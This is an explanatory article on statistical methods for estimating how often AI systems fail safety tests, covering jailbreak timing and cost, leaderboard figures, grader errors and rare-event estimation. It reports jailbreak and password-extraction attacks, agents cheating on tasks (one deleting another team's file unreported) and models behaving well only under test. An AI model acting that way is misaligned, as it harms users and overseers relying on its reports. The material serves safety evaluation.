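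In a safety test, a break takes the place of a death. The table shows ten invented testers who each have up to 40 hours to break a system. Four succeed, two give up early and four are still trying at the end.

| Hours worked | Testers still trying | What happens | Estimated chance that the system is still unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | One breaks the system | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | One breaks the system | 80% |
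| 8 | 8 | One gives up | 80% |
| 12 | 7 | One breaks the system | 69% |
| 20 | 6 | One gives up | 69% |
| 30 | 5 | One breaks the system | 55% |
| 40 | 4 | The test ends | 55% |

The last column is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. At each break, it multiplies the previous value by the share of remaining testers who did not succeed:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of testers still trying at time $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number who succeed at that time. The break at 12 hours multiplies 80% by 6/7, which gives 69%. Testers who give up count toward $n_i$ only until they leave.

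Averaging only the successful times gives about 12 hours, which makes the system look far weaker than it is. In total, the testers worked 237 hours for four breaks, or one break per 59 hours. The method assumes that people who gave up had the same chance of breaking the system as those who carried on. If they quit because they were stuck, the true chance that the system survives 40 hours is higher than 55%. With only ten testers, the 55% estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 20% to 80%.

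Survival analysis can count attempts instead of hours. The hazard is then the chance of a break on the next attempt, given that none has succeeded so far. For the MiniMax model, it was 44.2% on the first run but averaged about 13% over the next four, because the easiest requests had already dropped out. The hazard could instead rise if a person learns from each refusal. Survival analysis can handle both patterns, which a single rate per attempt cannot describe.

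Measuring the time needed to break a system is also useful when every system eventually breaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the institute had broken every system it tried, so recording only whether each system broke would not have distinguished them. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours, a 42-fold increase. These times come from professional attackers, so a beginner could need much longer.

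### What a reliable break costs

Resistance to attack can also be measured in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak for each of four leading models. It automatically combined known attack techniques into many variants and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and other serious threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak only if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

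| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every domain, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The last two results are censored, like those of the four testers who were still trying at 40 hours. FAR.AI treats them as censored and warns that the figures do not guarantee safety. If the whole unsuccessful search cost $14,000 and each dollar had the same chance of finding a break, the rule of three would support only the weaker claim that the average cost of a break is above about $4,700, with 95% confidence.

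The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, reports roughly 1,500 combined attacks. Hundreds of them succeeded against the two weaker models. Zero successes in 1,500 attempts would normally imply a success rate below 0.2%. That bound is too low here, because many of the attacks shared components and would have tended to fail together. FAR.AI also chose some of the combinations by expert judgement, so they are not a random sample.

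The price is more practical than a success rate because we can compare it with an attacker's likely budget. Almost anyone can spend $58, while $14,000 would stop a casual attacker but not a well-funded group. However, this is the price of finding the first break. A universal jailbreak is reusable, so if its finder posts it online, the next person pays almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

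The three-quarters threshold prevents a few lucky answers or grading mistakes from counting as a break. But it also excludes an attack that works on only 10% of the requests in a domain, even if that 10% includes the most dangerous ones. A model with no universal jailbreak may therefore still have the narrow, severe failures that make tail risks hard to measure.

FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who makes little effort and doesn't adapt. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The more than hundredfold gap in the table might therefore be smaller or larger for a skilled attacker, but two models that failed against hundreds of simple attacks are unlikely to do better against hard ones.

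### Gray Swan's current figures

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers many more models. It launched in the first week of December 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Gray Swan lists 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and its tests of chemical and biological safeguards each cover 54 models. The figures below are for three models with reports from mid-November.

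| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Under the limits worked out for Arena's test, a 1.4% rate per attempt is consistent with a rate of 1.4% to 51% within 50 unadapted attempts. For Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7%, the range is 5.7% to 95%. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from the single-attempt rates which model is more resistant to someone who tries 50 times. Gray Swan could resolve this by also publishing a within-50 rate.

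The cheating test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a cheating rate of 62.8%, so ordinary testing is enough to identify some bad agents. At the low end, a rate of 0.8% is an average over the 25 scenarios. It could mean a small chance of cheating in all of them, or a 20% chance in one scenario and none in the other 24, and the difference matters to a company whose work resembles that one scenario.

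Gray Swan also runs public contests, which supply attacks for its tests. In its November contest, break rates for 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The tracker lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million public attack attempts on 26 models, or 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants achieved a break.

An attempt in those totals is one message from a user. The published rates for the 2025 competition are per chat, and a chat can contain many messages. If a chat has ten messages and only the last one causes a break, the rate is 10% per message and 100% per chat. The two contests' rates could therefore differ severalfold even with the same models and attackers.

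### When the grader is wrong

All these rankings need a way to decide whether an answer was harmful. Arena used models for this because 55,125 agent runs were too many for people to read. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested 24 models in 904 scenarios, also used AI scoring and checked it against human judges. It warns that both human and AI judgements of behaviour can be unreliable or biased.

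As with human voters, false alarms distort the results most when failures are rare. Suppose Arena's graders caught every case of compliance but wrongly flagged 2.6% of refusals, the rate at which people disagreed with the AI grader that Baek and colleagues used. The MiniMax model's true rate would then be 42.7%, slightly below the measured 44.2%, but Inkling's would be 1.0%, less than a third of the measured 3.6%.

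Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely, because a request counts as broken if the grader flags any one of its runs. With a 2.6% false-alarm rate and independent mistakes, the grader would wrongly mark 12% of fully refused requests as broken after five attempts and 73% after 50. Mistakes on similar answers are likely to repeat, which would reduce these figures, but a within-50 rate is still hard to trust unless somebody has checked the flagged answers.

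That check is practical for the safest models. Inkling's 3.6% is about 132 runs. At ten minutes each, one person could read them and throw out the false alarms in three working days. The same person should also read a random sample of the other 3,543 runs to look for missed failures.

Different graders can also give the same model different scores under the same benchmark name. Stanford's page on *HarmBench* contrasts two versions. The original wraps harmful requests in 16 kinds of attack and uses an AI model as the judge. The version on Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends the requests without an attack and uses a different judge. A model could do well on the second version and badly on the first without contradiction.

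### Unknown attacks and the choice of test

Counting failures shares two other weaknesses with voting. The result depends on which prompts the testers chose, and it covers only attacks known at the time.

Testers can at least measure how much known attacks raise a system's failure rate. MLCommons, an industry consortium, proposes a "resilience gap": the share of acceptable answers without attacks minus the share with publicly known attacks, using the same graders both times. If a system gives acceptable answers to 99% of plain requests and 80% of attacked ones, its gap is 19 points. Averaging the two into a single score of 89.5% would hide the fact that these attacks, which take little effort, make the system 20 times as likely to fail.

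Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private so that developers can't train on them, but this means outsiders have to trust the company's choice of prompts. FAR.AI also withheld some of its attacks.

The definition of the system being tested can matter as much as the prompts. For its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters the developers had added. It ran open-weight models locally without separate safety filters, which is realistic because someone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But a company that runs an open model behind a good filter would be using a different, and probably safer, system than the one in the table.

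### How averages hide the tail again

The Safety Index combines five sets of tests into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that four are public evaluations and the fifth, which the firm wrote, tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. If the index didn't reward harmless answers, a model that refused everything would come first.

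But when a score also counts usefulness, a model can make up for more harmful answers by being more useful. Suppose refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. One model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones. Another refuses 95% and answers 98%. Both score 96, although the second gives harmful help five times as often. Artificial Analysis also charts refusal rates separately, and those are the better guide for a buyer worried about misuse.

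Averaging across kinds of harm causes the same problem even when harmless requests are excluded. A model that refuses 98% of requests in each of five equal categories has the same average as one that refuses all requests in four categories and 90% in the fifth. If the fifth category is chemical weapons, few people would call the two models equally safe.

*Pressure Reveals Character* scored models on 37 behaviours and found that those that did well on some tended to do well on others, with a general factor explaining a substantial part of the differences between models. This supports averaging, because an average is a fair summary of broad tendencies and is less noisy than any one test. But a rare leak may not follow the broad tendency, and a few dozen scenarios per behaviour were too few to show whether it did.

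No choice of weights would help with leaks, because the first version of Artificial Analysis's index doesn't cover data privacy. Artificial Analysis left it out because the right response depends so much on context, and plans to add it later.

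## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Counting failures can estimate their rate only if the tests produce some. A system that leaks once in ten million uses has a 90% chance of passing a million tests, and by the rule of three that record would show only that it leaks less than three times in a million. Several statistical methods can estimate lower rates by using information that a pass-or-fail count leaves out, such as how close each answer came to failing, but they also rely on an assumption that may be wrong.

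### Forecasting from the worst prompts

If a system passes one test on each of 1,000 prompts, some of those prompts may still have come much closer than others to causing a failure. A prompt with an elicitation probability $p$ of 1 in 10,000 is a worse sign than one with a $p$ of 1 in a billion, even if the system passes on both. Jones and colleagues use the pattern among the highest values of $p$ to forecast the highest $p$ in a much larger set of prompts. Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

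The tester first needs $p$ for every test prompt. Sampling thousands of answers to each one is expensive, so in most of their experiments Jones and colleagues chose one specific harmful sentence per topic and computed the exact probability that the model would write it. The tester then converts each $p$ to a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Write $S(\psi)$ for the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Among 1,000 test prompts, about one in 1,000 of all prompts should score above the highest, about two in 1,000 above the second highest, and so on. The tester plots the logarithms of these shares against the ten highest scores and fits a straight line by least squares:

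$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The worst of $n$ future prompts should score near the point where $S = 1/n$. This gives a forecast of $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, which the tester converts back to a probability.

Suppose the top 1% of prompts reach a $p$ of 0.000001 and the top 0.1% reach 0.0001. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so making the prompt ten times rarer adds about 0.41 to the score. The forecast adds the same amount for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

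| How rare the prompt is | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1 million (forecast) | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 100%. Between the two measured rows, $p$ rose a hundredfold. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach 1% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 100% for the worst of 100,000, and 10,000% for the worst of a million, which is impossible for a probability.

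The worst prompt accounts for only part of the risk, because many prompts with smaller failure probabilities add to it. If people send each of 100,000 prompts once, the same line implies roughly a one in ten chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk, and found that it could be high even when no single prompt was likely to cause a failure.

The method assumes that the line stays straight. Extreme value theory offers some support, since the highest values from many distributions tend toward one of three shapes, and for the Gumbel shape the line is straight. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink during training, so the choice is plausible but unproven. Small errors also grow as the line is extended. In the example, if the top 0.1% of prompts had reached 0.00005 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for the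 worst of 100,000 would be 0.6% instead of 1.7%.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst prompt in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been far off.

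Underestimates matter most for safety. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The baseline did worse because typical prompts provide little information about extreme ones.

These tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all from 2024. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku measured $p$ by sampling real answers, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any prompt's $p$ would exceed one half. No test extrapolated more than three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, but a company that tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion uses a day would need to extrapolate by six orders of magnitude.

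The main correction came in May 2026. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) forecast the highest probability, across real chatbot prompts that a filter had marked as toxic, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 open models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 others.

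They trace the error to several causes. The top scores in a small sample are noisy, and with ten points this noise makes forecasts too high on average. This fits the earlier finding that only 34% of forecasts were too low. If the true relationship is not a straight line, the forecast can miss in either direction. The most dangerous error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks, because the forecast is then too low and the data can't reveal it.

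Schwarzer and Niekum designed an experiment to study that last problem. They told a small model to keep a password secret and attacked it with a mixture of prompts, 0.32% of which an algorithm had optimised to extract the password. At that rate, a random set of 44 test prompts has an 87% chance of containing no optimised prompts, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. Fitting a better line to the test scores would not help, because those scores contain little information about the kind of prompt that is missing.

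Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until its worst scores follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold in the password experiment, and a gentler version cut it about threefold on the toxic prompts. Training against a risk score can teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies from a trained model for such leaks and found none.

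Other work has dealt with the computation needed to measure $p$. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated $p$ for whole harmful answers instead of one fixed sentence. They then used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to accurately predict the worst cases in the other 70%. But the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and the set consisted of 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, so a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups. The result supports the general approach more than it supports extrapolating to much larger sets.

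### Importance sampling

Extrapolation tries to predict failures without seeing any. Importance sampling deliberately makes them common and then corrects for having done so.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 includes a scanned document, and a system leaks data on 1% of those prompts and never on others. Its failure rate is one in a million, so a tester who draws 1,000 prompts from real use has only a 0.1% chance of seeing a leak. If the tester instead makes half of the 1,000 prompts scanned documents, about five will cause leaks. Scanned documents are now 5,000 times as common as in real use, so each leak counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure. Five leaks in 1,000 tests give an estimate of

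$$\frac{5 \times \tfrac{1}{5{,}000}}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

which is the correct rate. In general, if real use produces prompt $x$ with probability $P(x)$ and the tester picks it with probability $Q(x)$, each failure counts as $P(x)/Q(x)$.

The correction is exact on average, but the method still depends on knowing which kinds of prompts are likely to cause failures. Suppose the system also leaks on one ordinary prompt in 100,000, which raises its true failure rate to 11 in a million. There is a 99.5% chance that none of the 500 ordinary prompts in the test will cause a leak, and the tester will then report a rate about 11 times too low. If one does, that leak counts as about two failures, and the estimate rises to about 0.2%, some 180 times too high.

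### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches the failure in stages, using a score for how close each answer came to failing. The tester doesn't have to know in advance which prompts are dangerous.

The tester draws 1,000 prompts, scores the answers and keeps the 100 prompts with the highest scores. The next step is to make small random changes to those 100, rejecting any change that drops the score below the cutoff, until there are 1,000 prompts again. These represent the top 10% of the original distribution. Keeping the best 100 of the new set reaches the top 1%, and so on. If the tester makes five such cuts and then finds that 10% of the final set fail outright, the estimated failure rate is

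$$0.1^5 \times 0.1 = 0.000001$$

Since each new set reuses 100 old prompts, the procedure takes 5,500 tests. Plain testing would take a million tests to produce one failure on average.

The saving depends on the score changing before a failure occurs. For example, the score can guide the search if a system says steadily more about a secret before revealing it. But if the system behaves perfectly until it meets one particular phrase, the search will be random. Because the search proceeds by small changes, it can also stay near the first weakness it finds and miss others.

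Another drawback of both methods is that they work by causing many failures during testing, which is the reason Schwarzer and Niekum give for preferring extrapolation. Causing failures is acceptable when the failures are rude words, but it may be dangerous when the system being tested is an agent with access to real systems.

### What these methods have achieved on language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of the problem. They fed random text to tiny models with one, two or four layers and asked how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established these by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of random text, but allowed each estimation method only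 about 65,000 runs.

Two forms of importance sampling did best. The next best method splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, recombines parts from different inputs, and counts how many combinations would produce the rare token. With 65,000 inputs, this gives over four billion combinations without any search for a failure. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may not be true of real models.

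Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because a search for an input that produces a given output can fail even when that output's probability is easy to estimate. If a model scrambled its input like a cryptographic function, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone could estimate how often that output would occur by treating the outputs as random.

The ranking of the methods depends on how researchers score them. Importance sampling often found no failures and returned an estimate of zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring rule can't handle. They therefore first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in real use. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the raw estimates on the same kind of test and added a version of multilevel splitting that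 works on the model's internal activity. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting was the best or nearly the best method. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method did best because it usually overestimated, a bias a regulator might reasonably prefer.

Angell and colleagues studied realistic answers from five open models, giving each model 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer complied with the request in 1.6% of cases, but over 10,000 samples per request, the model complied at least once with 74% of them. To avoid so much sampling, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more likely to comply, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about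 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It also still needs an AI judge to recognise the harmful answers.

Multilevel splitting can work without access to a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied it to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper measured runaway answers, which waste computing power but are otherwise fairly harmless, and which are easy to score by length. Using 3,700 runs, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting produces more than 20,000 tokens on about one prompt in 3,000. Plain testing with the same number of runs would have found about one such answer.

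Their prompts were strings of about 40 text fragments, which a random procedure picked using a separate small model's vocabulary. Replacing that small model with another changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the estimates as comparisons under fixed conditions, not as rates in real use. That is enough to compare two systems if their ranking stays the same when the conditions change.

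*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a general toolkit of the same kind, but its experiments measured the readability of children's stories. None of these studies has estimated how often a leading model leaks private data in ordinary use.

### Taking the worst prior an assessor can defend

If a system has a clean record and no useful score for near misses, an assessor can still combine the record with earlier beliefs using Bayes' rule. But few people can defend a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the parts of the prior that the assessor can defend. The assessor then reports the worst result that any prior consistent with those parts would give.

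Suppose an assessor will defend one statement, that there is a 90% chance the system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. The assessor wants to be 95% sure that it fails no more than once in 1,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, shows that the worst prior for a claim of this kind has just two points. It puts the favourable 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the least impressive rate the statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. After $n$ clean tests, the odds that the claim is true are

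$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9999^n}{0.1 \times 0.999^n}$$

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 830 tests, whereas the rule of three would require 3,000. The defended statement therefore reduces the number of tests needed by more than 2,000. For cars, where testing can require millions of miles, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a reduction of this kind could make the testing feasible.

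An assessor who started with 50% confidence would need about 3,270 tests, slightly more than the rule of three requires. One who started with 95% would need none, because they would already have the required confidence. The method makes an assessor's beliefs explicit but doesn't show whether they are justified. For cars, the confidence might come from simulations and checks on individual safety systems. It is harder to say what would justify 90% confidence for a chatbot, because nobody can read a neural network line by line.

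A prior that is conservative for one claim may also be too optimistic for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prior for a different claim, that the next $m$ uses will all go well. With the same 90% statement, 3,000 clean tests and 1,000 future uses, its formula puts the doubtful 10% at a failure rate near 1 in 2,500 instead of just above 1 in 1,000. This is the worst case because a much higher rate would probably have shown up in the tests, and a much lower one would do little harm in the next 1,000 uses. The paper also cites earlier results in which small departures from independence between tests significantly affected the answer.

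### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

A long list of failures can still leave out the kind that matters most. The Good-Turing method uses the failures already on the list to estimate how incomplete the list is. Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose testers have recorded 200 failures and sorted them into kinds, such as leaks from scanned documents or leaks through calendar invitations. If 12 of the 200 are each the only example of their kind, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. This is the chance that a failure picked at random from the 200 has no match among the other 199. If the 200 failures came from 100,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure is about 12 in 100,000.

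The same idea can help when there are no failures at all. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for new species, in which testers sort every test by what the program did, whether or not anything went wrong. If 3,000 tests of an AI system with no failures include 30 situations that each came up only once, about 1% of future use will involve situations the tests never reached. That 1% is also a rough ceiling on the rate of undiscovered errors, because an error would be a new situation. The rule of three gives a lower ceiling, 0.1%, but it doesn't estimate how much of real use the tests have yet to cover.

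The estimate depends on how people define a kind of failure. It is 100% if they treat every failure as unique and zero if they put every leak in one category. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the method to machine learning, therefore treats the choice of categories as a central step. The estimate also performs poorly on small samples, so *A Natural Law of Succession* leaves it out of its main comparison.

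Repeated submissions make a list look more complete than it is. If 63 of the 200 failures here were copies of one discovery, like one person's 63 attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, counting them once would leave 138 failures. Thirteen of those would be the only example of their kind, so the estimate would rise from 6% to 9.4%.

The standard estimate also assumes testers fixed the number of tests in advance, but developers usually check results as they arrive and stop when they feel confident. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers an alternative that stays valid however often they check. Neither version measures severity, so the new kind of failure could be as minor as a misspelt name or as serious as a stolen database.

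### Attackers who don't draw from the tested prompts

All these methods estimate probabilities for prompts that arrive in a fixed pattern. The objection is that no calculation about the tested prompts can put an upper bound on what an adaptive attacker will achieve.

Importance sampling corrects its estimate to reflect ordinary use, so it can understate the danger posed by an attacker. In the scanned-document example, the method correctly estimates a failure rate of one in a million. But an attacker who learns about the weakness and sends only scanned documents will succeed on 1% of attempts, which is 10,000 times as often.

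Forecasts have the same difficulty, and even a little adaptation matters. When Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword requests without trying to make them more effective, the most effective of 25 versions of one request raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, and the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that even a tiny difference between the test and deployment prompts can make the forecast error arbitrarily large if the deployment is big enough.

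Even the worst-case prior in conservative Bayesian inference assumes that the failure rate stays fixed, so the method doesn't account for an attacker who is working to raise it. The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next failure will come from the same source as the earlier ones, but an attacker may be looking for a kind of failure that nobody has patched.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. If an attacker's strategy makes up at least one part in a million of that distribution, and the system fails on less than one in a billion of the distribution's prompts, the attacker can succeed at most 0.1% of the time. This guarantee would also cover a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But it requires accurately estimating a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and one part in a million is an optimistic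 assumption. A particular string of 40 tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, has a probability of about 1 in $10^{188}$. Testers therefore can't obtain the guarantee unless they can describe attacks in broad families instead of individual prompts.

A more practical reply is to sample attackers instead of prompts. The tester could recruit several hundred people, let each of them adapt freely so that the test includes adaptation, and record each person's chance of success within, say, 100 attempts. The tester could then use the highest scores to forecast how well the best of 10,000 similar people would do. The forecast would still miss a technique that none of the recruits knew, as the 44-prompt sets missed the optimised attacks.

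Jones and colleagues also propose continuing the forecast after release, using the prompts that people send. A developer could then see the highest elicitation probabilities rise as attackers improve, perhaps before any of them succeeds. This method depends on attackers improving gradually, so it gives no warning of an attack that already works when it is first used.

The objection is strongest against reassuring results. If a forecast from ordinary attempts gives the worst prompt a 1.7% chance of success, a skilled attacker should do at least that well, because they can send similar prompts. But a forecast of one in a billion doesn't limit how often a skilled attacker could succeed. The objection hardly applies to accidents, such as an assistant putting a salary in a budget summary.

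### What a vote would have to record

A voting site already collects a large sample of prompts that real people chose to type, which is valuable for these methods. The votes are much less useful because they leave out the details the methods need. The table lists what the site would have to store.

| Method | What the site would have to record |
|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecasting | Each system's elicitation probability on each prompt, from many fresh answers or from the model's own probabilities |
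| Importance sampling | Whether each answer failed, and how much more often the site used that kind of prompt than real users do |
| Multilevel splitting | How close each answer came to failing, on one scale for all prompts |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The number of tests and failures for each version of each system |
| Good-Turing estimation | The kind of each failure, using the same categories throughout |

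To study attackers who adapt, the site would also need an anonymous label for each person and the order of that person's attempts.

Voters could supply some of this by marking which answers failed and choosing a category. Getting them to rate near misses on a shared scale would be harder, because strangers score differently. Voters can't estimate elicitation probabilities, because each voter sees only one answer from each system, so the site would have to rerun the prompt itself. Arena ran each request five times for its agent safety ranking, but a request with a 1% chance of eliciting a failure would elicit none in five runs about 95% of the time. Five runs can therefore barely distinguish it from a request with a one-in-a-million chance.
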